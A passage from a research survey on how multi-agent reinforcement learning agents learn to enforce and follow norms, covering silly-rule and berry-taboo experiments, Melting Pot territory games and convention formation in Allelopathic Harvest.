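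Members can leave the group for a payoff of 0. Ignoring the signalling cost, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members know the rules but not how many punishers there are, so each estimates their share as α/(α + β). The starting values of α and β represent past experience. Meeting a punisher adds 1 to α, and meeting a non-punisher adds 1 to β.

A long-standing member might start with α = 30 and β = 20, for an estimate of 0.6. Meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 30/51, or about 0.59. A member whose confidence has been shaken might start with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8. The estimate is still 0.6, but one non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4, so staying now looks like a mistake.

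Silly rules give members more chances to correct a wrong estimate. In the model they add interactions without replacing important ones, so if 90% of interactions involve silly rules, a member goes through ten interactions for every important one. In nine of those ten, the member can see whether a bystander punishes, at no risk to the victim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if signalling doesn't lower members' payoffs, the disadvantage of not knowing the share of punishers shrinks to zero as the share of silly interactions, d, approaches 1. In their proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions before deciding whether to stay. With d = 0.9999, that is 100 interactions, of which an average of only 0.01 is important.

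The argument fails if signalling lowers a punisher's payoff too much. Suppose 60% of members are punishers. A potential victim then averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in an important interaction, and each member is the potential victim half the time, so an important interaction is worth 0.1 to a member on average. If signalling takes c = 0.02 from a punisher in each interaction and every rule is important, the punisher nets 0.08 per interaction. If 90% of interactions involve silly rules, the punisher loses 0.2 to signalling for every 0.1 it gains, and should leave the group.

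The simulations used 1,000 groups per setting. When members were confident and the cost c was 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their members. At lower costs, groups with more silly rules also survived.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then weakened members' confidence while leaving the true share of punishers at 60%. With a low signalling cost, about 75% of the groups in which 90% of interactions were silly still existed after 250 time steps (each long enough for about one important interaction per member). These groups had 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilizing. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was the better outcome because members of such a group do better outside it.

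These results depend on the assumption that a punisher enforces every rule. If people enforced dress codes but ignored theft, anyone who saw them enforce dress codes would wrongly expect them to punish theft too. The members also never learn to punish, because each is fixed as a punisher or a non-punisher from the start.

### Poisonous berries

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied agents that had to learn how to punish. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, looked for berries on a 33-by-12 grid. Each agent had its own neural network with a memory, saw a 15-by-15 window of coloured pixels, and started by acting at random. Agents could move, turn and fire a beam at each other. An episode lasted 1,000 steps.

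There were 24 kinds of berry, each a different colour, and one kind was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate the berry, and after that every berry the agent ate was worth 1 point instead of 4. By then the agent had eaten many other berries and possibly met several other agents, so it faced a severe credit assignment problem and had little chance of working out the cause.

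A taboo could help by making the bad consequence follow the act sooner. If an agent ate a forbidden berry, the other agents saw it change colour and earned points by hitting it with the beam. This mark disappeared after one hit. Köster and colleagues explain in a later draft, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), that the offender couldn't see its own mark because seeing it would have told the agent immediately which berries to avoid.

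| Event | Agent that acts | Agent that is hit | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a berry | +4 | | +4 |
| Eating a berry while poisoned | +1 | | +1 |
| Hitting an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Hitting a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

An agent loses 20 points whenever it fires the beam, but if it hits an offender, it receives the 35 points the offender loses, for a net gain of 15 points. This is almost as much as it gets from eating four berries. The group still loses 20 points each time, so the taboo benefits the group only if it prevents enough poisoning.

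Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, no berry was forbidden, so no agent was ever marked and firing never earned a reward. The second had only the important rule, which forbade the poisonous berry. The third added the silly rule, which forbade a harmless berry. The agents could not tell the two rules apart unless they worked out what the poison did.

### Punishment first, compliance second

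All the populations first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents, since each such hit reduces the reward of both agents. Populations without taboos learned this fastest because they had no reason to hit anyone.

In populations with taboos, agents also became better at hitting offenders, so the number of successful punishments rose steeply. It later fell, around the time agents began to eat fewer forbidden berries. Köster and colleagues conclude that agents had to learn to punish before they could learn to comply. An agent that eats a forbidden berry learns little from slow or unreliable punishment, but once others punish promptly, eating one usually leads to a large loss soon afterwards.

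Agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Those with one taboo did, and those with two learned to do so more effectively. At first, populations with two taboos ate more forbidden berries than those with one, because twice as many kinds were forbidden. The extra violations gave their agents more chances to punish, and later these populations ate fewer forbidden berries in total.

Avoiding poison did not always lead to higher reward. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared the total reward of 15 populations with one taboo and 15 with two. The populations with two taboos earned significantly more in the fourth period (t(28) = 3.94, p = 0.0005), the fifth (t(28) = 3.26, p = 0.003) and the sixth (t(28) = 2.43, p = 0.022). Only the first two of these differences remained significant after correction for the ten comparisons.

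The gain in reward was therefore limited to the middle of training. Köster and colleagues suggest that the reward continually lost to enforcing a useless rule may have cancelled out the benefit later. The agents may also have avoided poison in wasteful ways, such as moving more slowly. One correct punishment reduces the group's reward by as much as eating about seven berries while poisoned, since each of those berries is worth 3 points less than usual.

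The second taboo also seemed to make accurate punishment more stable. Some populations with only one taboo learned to punish accurately and then went back to hitting unmarked agents, but no population with two taboos did.

Köster and colleagues predicted that the silly rule would help more in larger groups, where agents see more offences and travel less far to punish them. They also expected it to help more when poison was harder to trace. To test these predictions, they varied three settings and measured how much the silly rule raised total reward in the middle of training.

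| Setting | Values tested | Did the benefit of the silly rule vary with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in each episode | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Yes: F(4, 58) = 3.14, p = 0.02 |
| Kinds of berry | 16, 20, 24, 28 | Yes: F(3, 52) = 2.98, p = 0.04 |
| Steps before poison takes effect | 50, 75, 100, 125, 150 | Yes: F(4, 60) = 4.36, p = 0.004 |

The benefit tended to change in the predicted directions, but not steadily. For example, it was largest with eight agents, the number in the original experiment, rather than ten. The researchers also chose to compare the part of training where the original settings had shown a benefit, which may have favoured those settings. The tests show that the benefit depends on the environment, but they are weaker evidence for the explanations behind the predictions.

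### Testing agents one at a time

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked more closely at how the silly rule helps. The paper reports the same test results for total reward as the 2020 paper, so it is not an independent replication. Its new evidence comes from comparing populations and from testing agents on their own.

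If early punishment teaches agents to comply, populations that punish more at the start should suffer less poisoning later. The researchers measured punishment in the first fifth of training and poisoning in the second fifth. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more spent much less time poisoned. The relationship was weaker among the 15 populations with two taboos and could have been due to chance.

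Köster and colleagues then tested the agents in something like a psychology experiment. They saved each agent at 20 points in training, switched off its learning, and put it in an otherwise empty room with either one berry or one marked agent. They ran each test 20 times and recorded how long the agent took to eat the berry or fire at the marked agent, up to a limit of 30 steps.

Agents from both taboo conditions had learned to avoid the poisonous berry even when no one was there to punish them. Agents trained with two taboos avoided it more than those trained with one, and were quicker to fire at a marked agent. Quicker punishment early in training was again associated with less interest in the poisonous berry later.

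| Relationship between early punishment and later poisoning | One taboo | Two taboos |
|---|---|---|
| Populations during normal play | r = −0.79, p = 0.0004 | r = −0.39, p = 0.15 |
| Agents tested alone, averaged by population | r = −0.86, p < 0.0001 | r = −0.46, p = 0.085 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that populations that punished more always had proportionately less poisoning, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The 2021 draft reported a slightly stronger correlation for populations with two taboos during normal play (r = −0.5, p = 0.057). It suggested that the relationship might be harder to detect in these populations because nearly all of them punished a lot.

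The solo tests show that the agents had learned something about the berries themselves. An agent that avoided the poisonous berry only when others were watching would have eaten it when alone. However, the tests don't prove that early punishment caused the later avoidance. Some populations may have learned everything faster, including how to see, move and aim, which could have made them better at both punishing violations and avoiding the poisonous berry.

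The comparison between one taboo and two is stronger evidence, because the experimenters decided which populations got the second taboo. But the second taboo gave agents both more experience of being punished and more practice at punishing. To separate these effects, researchers could train punishers with one taboo or two, then add new learners to each group with only the poisonous berry forbidden. If practice at punishing explains the benefit, the new learners should comply sooner among punishers trained with two taboos.

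### Why practice carries over

To punish an offender, an agent has to notice the offender's mark, get close, aim and fire. Köster and colleagues point out that these steps are all directed at the offender rather than the berry, so an agent that has practised punishing violations of one rule can punish violations of another. Compliance doesn't carry over in this way, because learning to avoid a teal berry doesn't teach an agent to avoid a pink one.

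In a payoff table, "punish" is usually a single choice that always works, so a player can't get better at it. Practice had an effect in the berry world because agents had to learn to punish through basic movements.

The berry world also made it as easy as possible for practice at punishing violations of one rule to carry over to the other. Agents that broke either rule looked the same and were worth the same 15 points to whoever punished them. If agents had to see the offence for themselves, or if different offences called for different punishments, some of the skill would apply to only one rule. Human societies have rules about how to punish as well as what to punish, and these vary substantially between societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*.

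A rule doesn't have to be silly to provide practice in punishing violations. A second poisonous berry with its own taboo might have worked just as well, since it would also have produced more offenders to punish. The 2021 draft gives a practical reason to expect silly rules in real societies. People can invent silly rules whenever they like, but to add a useful one, someone has to know what causes harm.

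### What the environment supplied

The environment, rather than the agents, set which berries were forbidden. It also marked every offender without error and rewarded any agent that punished one. Köster and colleagues say that they did not show how norms emerge or prove that punishment will evolve. They note that the agents had an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing.

They compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker could declare an act unlawful but no public force carried out the punishment. Citizens had to shun outlaws and could take their property or even kill them without consequences. The comparison makes the division of labour in the experiment seem less artificial, but an Icelander still needed a reason to act on the declaration.

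None of the three conditions tested whether agents would punish offenders without a reward for doing so. Agents soon stopped firing in the condition with no taboos, but they also had no marked offenders to fire at. Researchers could test this by marking offenders without rewarding anyone for punishing them. Punishers would then lose 20 points for every hit, so agents that learn only from their own reward would probably stop punishing, as the Sugarscape punishers did.

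Köster and colleagues suggest several ways a reward for punishing might have arisen among people. A small tendency to copy others could be enough if groups also punish members who fail to punish. People might also have started by helping victims retaliate, and the victims might have rewarded them for it. The researchers expect that if agents in the berry world were marked for ignoring an offender, others would learn to punish those agents too, but did not test this.

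*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) criticises the berry experiments on other grounds. Berries were so plentiful that one agent's gain was never another's loss, and the population was always twelve. Dasgupta and Musolesi instead studied five agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

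They tried two reward schemes. In one, modelled on the berry experiments, an agent spent 10 points to punish a cheat and got 12 back, so punishing was profitable in itself. In the other it got only 7 back, so it lost 3 points overall and could benefit only indirectly, for example through a better reputation that might attract better partners.

In the berry experiments, the designers fixed the content of the rule, and the agents learned to punish offenders and avoid becoming offenders themselves. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents instead infer the rules from others' behaviour, without any punishment. The paper leaves open what motivates agents to comply.

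Language models, too, can follow a rule they are given more reliably than one they have to infer. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without breaking an arbitrary rule 90.7% of the time when told the rule, but only 44.0% of the time when it had to work the rule out from what others did and who was punished.

### From forbidden berries to other agents' food

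A designer could use the same method to teach agents to respect possession. For example, an agent could become marked whenever it takes food from a patch that another agent has occupied for the last five steps, and others could earn 15 points by hitting it. The berry results suggest that agents would first learn to punish intruders and then to stay away from occupied patches. Adding a silly rule might speed this up, especially if intrusions were too rare to give agents much practice at punishing.

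The outcome would be little evidence of whether agents come to respect possession on their own, because the designer would have set the convention by choosing whom to mark. If the designer instead marked holders that refused to give way to newcomers, agents could learn the anti-bourgeois rule by the same process.

A possession rule would also be harder for agents to follow than a berry taboo. A poisonous berry is always the same colour, so an agent can recognise it by sight. An apple on an occupied patch looks like an apple on a free one, so the agent would have to keep track of who holds the patch. The berry agents had a memory that could help with this, but their task never required them to remember who held what.

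The temptation to break the rule is also greater. In the berry world, an agent can skip a forbidden berry and eat another nearby, and it benefits from skipping the berry if it is poisonous. But an agent that leaves an occupied patch alone may have nothing to eat. If the patch would yield ten berries, an intruder could gain 40 points, so a single fine of 35 would not deter it even if punishment were certain.

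Unlike eating a forbidden berry, which harms at most the eater, theft has a victim who may have its own reasons to fight back. This could reduce the need to reward bystanders for punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi compared punishment by the other player in a game with punishment by outsiders. Populations ended up cooperating more when outsiders punished, but earned significantly more in total when players punished their own partners. The agents had no possessions to defend, so the finding may not apply to holders and intruders.

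Punishers in the berry world also take their reward from the offender. If the same agents had to respect possession, they would need to learn an exception for taking from thieves. That exception is only as reliable as the mark. The environment always records who ate which berry, but two agents can each act as the first occupant of a patch, like the swallowtail butterflies that had occupied the same hilltop on alternate days. A bystander that arrives after the fight has started may be unable to tell which is the thief.

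## Melting Pot and its territory games, 2021–2022

The berry agents learned their taboos in a population of twelve, and the experimenters never paired them with agents from outside it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presented a suite of games for testing how trained agents perform with unfamiliar agents. In some of these games, agents earn reward by claiming and holding territory.

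### Why test agents among strangers

Multi-agent reinforcement learning had no widely accepted equivalent to testing an image classifier on pictures it did not see in training. Agents could therefore score well by overfitting to their partners, that is, by learning habits that worked only with the agents they trained alongside, as the Hanabi agents did with their private codes.

Testing a single agent in a new situation requires a new environment, which takes about as much work to build as a new computer game. With several agents, designers can create a new test by keeping the same world and replacing the other agents. For example, an agent that has learned to share a map with peaceful neighbours faces a new problem when violent ones replace them.

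Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars, or most of the traffic. So it needs cars that do well in many situations, cope with strangers (including people), and still do well if every car on the road drives as they do.

### How the tests work

Each Melting Pot game takes place in a physical world called the substrate, which consists of a map, objects and rules of movement. Researchers can train agents on the substrate by any method and for as long as they like. The agents they then submit for testing are called the focal population.

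The suite's designers have already trained other agents, called the background population, on the same substrate and held them back for testing. A test scenario combines a substrate with a background population. Focal agents never train in test scenarios and do not learn further during the test, although an agent with memory can still react to what it saw earlier in the episode.

In resident mode, focal agents are the majority and a few strangers join them, which tests whether the group's habits persist. In visitor mode, one or a few focal agents join a majority of strangers, often to test whether the focal agents adapt to the local conventions. The 2021 version also had a "universalization" test, which filled every place with copies of one focal agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved like it.

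The score is the average reward of the focal agents, and it leaves out whatever the background agents earn. Rewards differ greatly between games, so the designers rescale each score as

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

where the lowest score usually comes from an agent that acts at random. The highest usually comes from an "exploiter", an agent that the designers train directly in the test scenario. In one scenario, for example, random agents earned 1.8, exploiters 273.4 and the agents under test 27.3. The rescaled score is 25.5/271.6, or about 0.09.

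The designers often gave background agents a particular character by adding rewards in training, such as a point for hitting a rival. For more complicated behaviour, they trained several simple skills and wrote rules for switching between them. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

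### Claiming walls with paint

In the Territory substrates, the valuable resources are sections of wall. Each agent has its own colour and claims a section by touching it or by shooting paint up to two squares. After a delay of 100 steps in the 2021 version and 25 in the 2022 version, the section starts to give that agent reward, at an average rate of 0.01 points per step. In a 1,000-step episode under the 2021 rules, an agent can therefore get at most about 9 points from one section.

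Another agent can take a claimed section by painting over it, but then also has to wait for the paint to dry. Under the 2022 rules, two neighbours that each repaint the same section every 20 steps both earn nothing from it. If they divide ten disputed sections equally and leave each other's alone, each earns 0.05 points per step.

Each agent also has a zapping beam. Two hits permanently destroy a section of wall, which then no longer gives anyone reward or blocks movement. An agent that gets hit once (twice in the 2022 version) is out for the rest of the episode, and all its walls become unclaimed. In the earlier apple field, a hit removed a rival for only 25 steps. Losing a fight is much worse in Territory, but an agent also has more to gain by shooting first, because it can then claim the rival's walls.

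The three maps differ mainly in how clearly they suggest a division.

| Map | Agents | Starting positions | What suggests a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory: Open | 9 | Close together in an open space, away from the walls | Very little, and some areas have more walls than others |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Each in a separate room | The walls of the rooms |
| Territory: Inside Out (added in 2022) | 5 | Around the outside of a maze | Nothing fixed, because the maze changes every episode |

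The agents can't send messages, so they can only settle borders by moving, painting and shooting. An agent can paint through a double wall and claim the far side, which its neighbour might reasonably see as mildly aggressive. In Inside Out, agents move towards the middle and soon run into each other. They can't memorise a border from training, so they have to reach a new tacit agreement in every episode.

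In Rooms, a peaceful division is available from the start, and an agent has to destroy valuable walls to break it. But an agent that invades leaves its own room unguarded, which gives its other neighbours a reason to invade too, so one attack can set off fighting across the map.

These agents have more of the information a possession rule requires than the apple-field agents did. They can see whose colour is on a wall, which gives them an accurate record of who holds what, and the ones in the benchmark tests also had a memory. The designers supplied this record but left the agents to learn whether to respect it.

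### What a good score means in each scenario

The 2022 scenarios put agents among neighbours ranging from very aggressive to completely passive. The table shows what the designers consider good play.

| Situation | What can earn a high score |
|---|---|
| An aggressor joins a focal group | Defending territory, or fleeing to free walls elsewhere |
| A focal agent joins a group of aggressors | Guarding against attack from every side |
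| A passive agent joins a focal group | Dividing the unclaimed land without starting a wider conflict |
| A focal agent joins a passive group | Claiming as much of the map as possible |
| A tolerant agent joins a focal group (Inside Out only) | Tolerating it in return |
| A focal agent joins a tolerant group (Inside Out only) | Claiming a large territory |

The aggressors received no extra reward for attacking. They became aggressive while training alongside agents that did receive one, and they still tried to earn points from walls. Peaceful training could produce agents that share land fairly but have lost the ability to defend themselves. A focal group that does well against an aggressor has probably kept that ability.

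The passive agents neither move nor claim anything. When one joins a focal group, its share of the walls is free, and the agent that takes them may end up with more land than it can defend. A good score could mean that the group handled this well, or that nobody noticed the free land. Agapiou and colleagues suggest comparing that score with the score of a focal agent placed among only passive agents. An agent that does badly there probably didn't recognise the opportunity in either case.

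The 2021 scenarios for Territory: Open used a different kind of stranger, which ran around claiming as much territory as it could but rarely fired. According to Leibo and colleagues, it was often right to shoot the stranger early, before it could disrupt how the residents had learned to divide the map. Agents could therefore score highly by permanently removing a newcomer that had hardly attacked anyone.

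### Hawk-dove on a map

*Chicken in the matrix* is a version of the hawk-dove game in which agents move around collecting red items, which stand for hawk, and green items, which stand for dove. When one agent hits another with a beam, both receive rewards that depend on what they have each collected. Two doves get 3 each, a hawk that meets a dove gets 5 while the dove gets 2, and two hawks get 0 each.

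An agent can also mix the strategies. In the 2021 version, an agent with three red items and one green counted as playing hawk with probability 3/4. Against an agent with only green items, it earned 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5 points, and the other agent earned 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25.

If agents meet at random and can't coordinate, hawk and dove do equally well when half the population plays each, and everyone averages 2.5. Pairs that always coordinate on one hawk and one dove average 3.5, more than the 3 that two doves average. In principle, a possession rule could produce that coordination. But the game has no patch to hold and no holder role, so agents have to coordinate by watching what others are collecting or by taking turns.

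The 2021 rules also penalized yielding in a way not reflected in the payoffs. The agent that earned less from a meeting was removed for 200 steps, so a dove that met a hawk got 2 points and then missed a fifth of the episode. In 2022, both agents were removed after each meeting, for 50 steps in the eight-player version and 5 in a new two-player version.

Some scenarios put a focal agent among strangers that always play dove, so its best response is to play hawk. In others, the strangers play dove until someone plays hawk against them once or twice, then play hawk against everyone from then on. In the two-player version, one partner copies the focal agent's last move, and the designers recommend taking turns with it.

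### Scores in 2021 and 2022

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, a standard method; V-MPO, a newer one that did well on single-agent tasks; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. They trained each in a selfish version, in which each agent earns its own reward, and a prosocial version, in which all agents share the group's average reward. The table lists the selfish agents' score first in each pair and the prosocial agents' score second. All scores are average points before rescaling.

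| Test (2021) | A3C | V-MPO | OPRE | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with training partners | 77.3 / 19.7 | 62.6 / 23.0 | 60.6 / 58.5 | | 4.8 |
| Open, one stranger joins | 53.1 / 7.3 | 40.5 / 17.1 | 44.3 / 21.1 | 45.1 | 4.7 |
| Open, joining eight strangers | 60.4 / 7.1 | 94.2 / 39.0 | 58.2 / 19.3 | 60.5 | 7.5 |
| Rooms, with training partners | 236.3 / 199.4 | 54.4 / 233.3 | 220.3 / 112.2 | | 10.4 |
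| Rooms, one aggressor joins | 186.4 / 160.4 | 128.0 / 161.5 | 158.0 / 70.6 | 203.8 | 9.1 |
| Rooms, joining eight aggressors | 27.3 / 12.9 | 5.7 / 4.3 | 6.2 / 15.3 | 273.4 | 1.8 |
| Chicken, with training partners | 15.6 / 23.8 | 12.5 / 22.3 | 14.8 / 24.7 | | 1.0 |
| Chicken, joining seven doves | 70.2 / 26.4 | 76.7 / 33.7 | 72.4 / 21.2 | 98.9 | 3.9 |

Selfish A3C agents in Rooms did very well among themselves and lost only about a fifth of their score when an aggressor joined them. An A3C agent alone among aggressors earned almost nothing by comparison, while the exploiter earned ten times as much in the same scenario. The exploiter did better among aggressors than the A3C agents did among peaceful partners. A possible reason, based on the designers' notes, is that aggressors often remove each other, and a visitor can then claim their land.

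Prosocial training lowered every score in Territory: Open. Shared reward makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped, because a wall that yields 0.01 points per step adds only about 0.001 to the average reward of nine agents. The increase is the same whichever agent claims the wall, so a prosocial agent has no reason to prefer its own claim to another agent's, and little reason to practise defending it.

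Prosocial OPRE agents clearly overfit to their training partners in Open. They earned nearly as much as selfish OPRE agents with those partners, but less than half as much when a stranger joined and a third as much among eight strangers. Leibo and colleagues describe the same pattern in two other games, where prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative strangers could exploit them.

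In Chicken, prosocial agents earned more than selfish ones with their training partners but much less among doves, where agents score high by playing hawk. The background agents' rewards were much higher when they met prosocial agents, though slightly less evenly distributed, probably because only some of them found a prosocial agent to exploit.

Prosocial training did help V-MPO in Rooms. Selfish V-MPO agents earned only 54.4 with their training partners, but more than twice that when an aggressor joined them. Leibo and colleagues do not explain this odd result. They trained each algorithm only once per substrate, so it may be a quirk of one run. A single run also can't show whether separately trained agents would divide the map in the same way.

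For the 2022 version, Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per substrate. A3C, renamed ACB, moved from last place to first across the whole suite, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. The researchers think it rose mainly because it gained a component that keeps the scale of rewards steady during training, which V-MPO already had in 2021. Selfish agents again did better than prosocial ones overall. Prosocial agents did best in several social dilemmas, but the paper's examples do not include Territory or Chicken.

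Rescaled scores for Territory need particular care. A single exploiter trained among the Inside Out aggressors did no better than random, which makes the other agents' scores look too high. Random agents also beat some trained agents in two scenarios that should have been easy, where a visitor joined passive agents in Rooms or tolerant ones in Inside Out. Some agents may have learned habits that worked only with the neighbours they had in training.

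### Later results

To give agents more varied training partners, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *RPM*, saved earlier versions of their agents, sorted them by the reward they had earned, and randomly selected players from them for later training. The method scored highest in the one Chicken scenario they tested, while OPRE did about as badly as random play. They trained for 200 million steps, a fifth as many as in the original benchmark.

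In 2023, outside teams submitted agents to a contest with four substrates. AIcrowd, the host, lists Territory: Rooms among them. *Melting Pot Contest*, by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, reports that entries outperformed established baselines but also revealed weaknesses in how the contest measured cooperation. *Beyond the high score* (2025) responds to these weaknesses by listing what each scenario demands of an agent and estimating each entry's abilities from its pattern of scores.

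More recent work leaves it unclear how much agents have improved in Territory. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) include experiments on Inside Out, and *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses Chicken. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses a newer version of the suite to test whether one network can play many distinct characters, but on three other substrates. Some studies use the games without unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, trains and evaluates agents only on the original substrates, so its scores don't measure overfitting to partners.

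The same kind of test now exists for agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 contest in which agents had to work out what counts as cooperation in situations their developers had not seen.

### Does Melting Pot test respect for possession?

Leibo and colleagues list property and convention-following among the concepts that Territory involves, but call the list only a rough guide. A high score shows that agents can do well alongside certain unfamiliar co-players. Those co-players were also trained by reinforcement learning, and in the 2022 Territory scenarios the aggressors were trained with the same algorithm as some of the agents under test. People might draw borders in different places, forgive an accidental shot, or regard an empty room as someone else's, so only tests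 with people can show whether agents' conventions fit human ones.

The score also doesn't measure what happens to everyone else. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, which announced the 2023 contest, defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But when a single visitor joins eight strangers, the score is only the visitor's own reward, so an agent that removes all eight and paints the whole map can get an excellent score.

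Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the background agents' rewards, which would reveal some of this harm. That measure would not help in the passive scenarios, because passive agents earn nothing whether or not the visitor removes them.

Territory also has no scenario in which the residents follow a clear possession rule that a visitor has to learn. Other substrates do test conventions this way. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, for example, four visitors that prefer red berries join twelve residents that plant green ones, and everyone does better if the visitors plant green too. A Territory version could test whether visitors recognise and adapt to the anti-bourgeois rule, using residents that always give up a wall to a newcomer and move on to another.

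The suite does include agents that respect a border, but the designers chose that border and enforced it. In *Commons Harvest: Partnership*, two agents have to guard a room of apples together. To train background agents that would be reliable partners, the designers penalised them for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room, so each learned to stay on its own side.

Disabling a holder's beam would be as useful a test here as in the apple field, because researchers could count how often another agent still avoids painting that holder's walls. Melting Pot already records events such as one agent hitting another, so the test would mainly need new background agents and a different score.

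## Learning an unknown rule from others' conduct and sanctions, from 2020

In the berry-taboo experiments, the designers decided which berry to forbid. Since 2020, researchers have also studied agents that must form a rule themselves or discover one that others already follow. Few of these rules concern possession, but an agent that joins a new group would have to learn the local possession rule from the same kinds of evidence: what others do, what they leave alone and whom they punish.

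### Settling on a crop

*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) studies a farming game called Allelopathic Harvest, which later became part of Melting Pot. The game has 24 agents and 685 berry plants, split evenly among five colours at the start of each episode. Agents can eat ripe berries and recolour unripe ones. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, and the effect accelerates, so agents can eat the most when the whole field is one colour. Agents differ on which colour is best, because each gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other.

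The agents are model-free learners, so they adjust their behaviour based on its results and do not plan ahead. Köster and colleagues compare this to forming a habit. Many accounts of convention, such as Lewis's, require common knowledge, and the experiment tested whether habit alone could be enough for a convention.

A single-colour field is stable once it exists. Let F(x) be the rate at which a colour ripens when it covers a share x of the field. An agent that changes a small share δ to its favourite colour, which it values t times as highly as the main crop, gains tF(δ). It loses F(1) − F(1 − δ) because the main crop now ripens more slowly. Replanting therefore doesn't pay as long as

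t < [F(1) − F(1 − δ)] / F(δ)

For example, suppose F(x) = x³ and the agent can replant a tenth of the field. The main crop's ripening rate falls from 1 to 0.729, a loss of 0.271, while the new crop ripens at a rate of only 0.001. To gain by replanting, the agent would have to value its favourite colour more than 271 times as highly as the main crop's colour. In most of the experiments, it valued its favourite twice as highly. When the field started all yellow, agents with four different tastes left it yellow, ate as much as possible and stopped firing at each other.

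Reaching a single colour from a mixed field was much harder. Even when all 24 agents had the same taste, they stopped planting once their colour covered about 58% of the field. They would all have benefited from more planting, but each gained more by eating while others planted. When four groups of six had different tastes, they kept undoing each other's planting, and no colour became much more common than the others.

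In longer runs, agents learned to plant colours they did not prefer. Eleven agents preferred red, three groups of 5, 4 and 4 each preferred another colour, and none preferred the fifth. If every agent had planted its favourite, red would have covered about 46% of the field. Köster and colleagues measure a convention's strength by how far the actual mix of colours differs from this prediction. At first each group planted its own colour. Later the blue group and then the yellow group began planting red, and red spread further.

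### Why one crop wins

When the largest group was below a threshold size, agents hardly contributed to a shared crop. Above that size, they often planted enough to reach the 58% limit, though some runs with a large group still ended with a mixed field and little to eat.

When 16 agents mildly preferred one colour of berry and 8 preferred another, the smaller group could shift the field towards its own colour if its members got a large enough reward for eating it. Groups in which every member got 3 points for its favourite berry generally did better than a group whose members got between 2 and 5 points, averaging 3. Köster and colleagues had expected a few especially keen members to help their group by planting first.

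When the four groups were the same size, the experimenters made each colour brighter in turn, and each time that colour came to dominate. Brightness made berries stand out in the agents' visual input, but it did not affect how the berries grew or what they were worth. A possession rule could gain a similar advantage if agents can easily see who holds a patch.

The agents could form these conventions without punishment. They agreed more fully when the experimenters disabled the beam, which in this game removed any agent it hit from play for 200 steps. When walls divided the field into quarters, agents competed more closely for nearby berries and fired the beam more often.

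Habits also made the agents inflexible. In one test, the experimenters trained 12 networks and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode, so the most popular colour varied between episodes. The agents could have earned more by working out which colour that was and planting it. They did not learn to do this, although each had a memory. Agents with such fixed habits would have trouble joining a group that follows a different convention.

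### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, wanted agents to use punishment to strengthen a convention without being told which one. Their design, the Classifier Norm Model, gives each agent a classifier, a neural network that predicts what the group will punish. It works as follows:

1. Whenever an agent has another within range of its beam, the environment records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval.
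2. Every agent receives all these records and uses them to train its own classifier, which estimates the probability of disapproval from a single image.
3. If an agent fires when its classifier puts that probability at 50% or more, it gets a bonus α. If it fires when the probability is lower, it loses β.
4. The agent learns from its ordinary reward plus these bonuses and penalties. It also receives the classifier's current prediction as an input when it chooses an action.
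5. After a fixed amount of training, the classifier stops learning, but the agent continues.

In step 2, the classifier learns by reducing the average of

−z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))

where c is the image, Ψ(c) is the predicted probability of disapproval, and z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it did not. If the classifier predicts 0.9 and the agent fires, the error is about 0.11. If the agent holds fire, the error is about 2.3.

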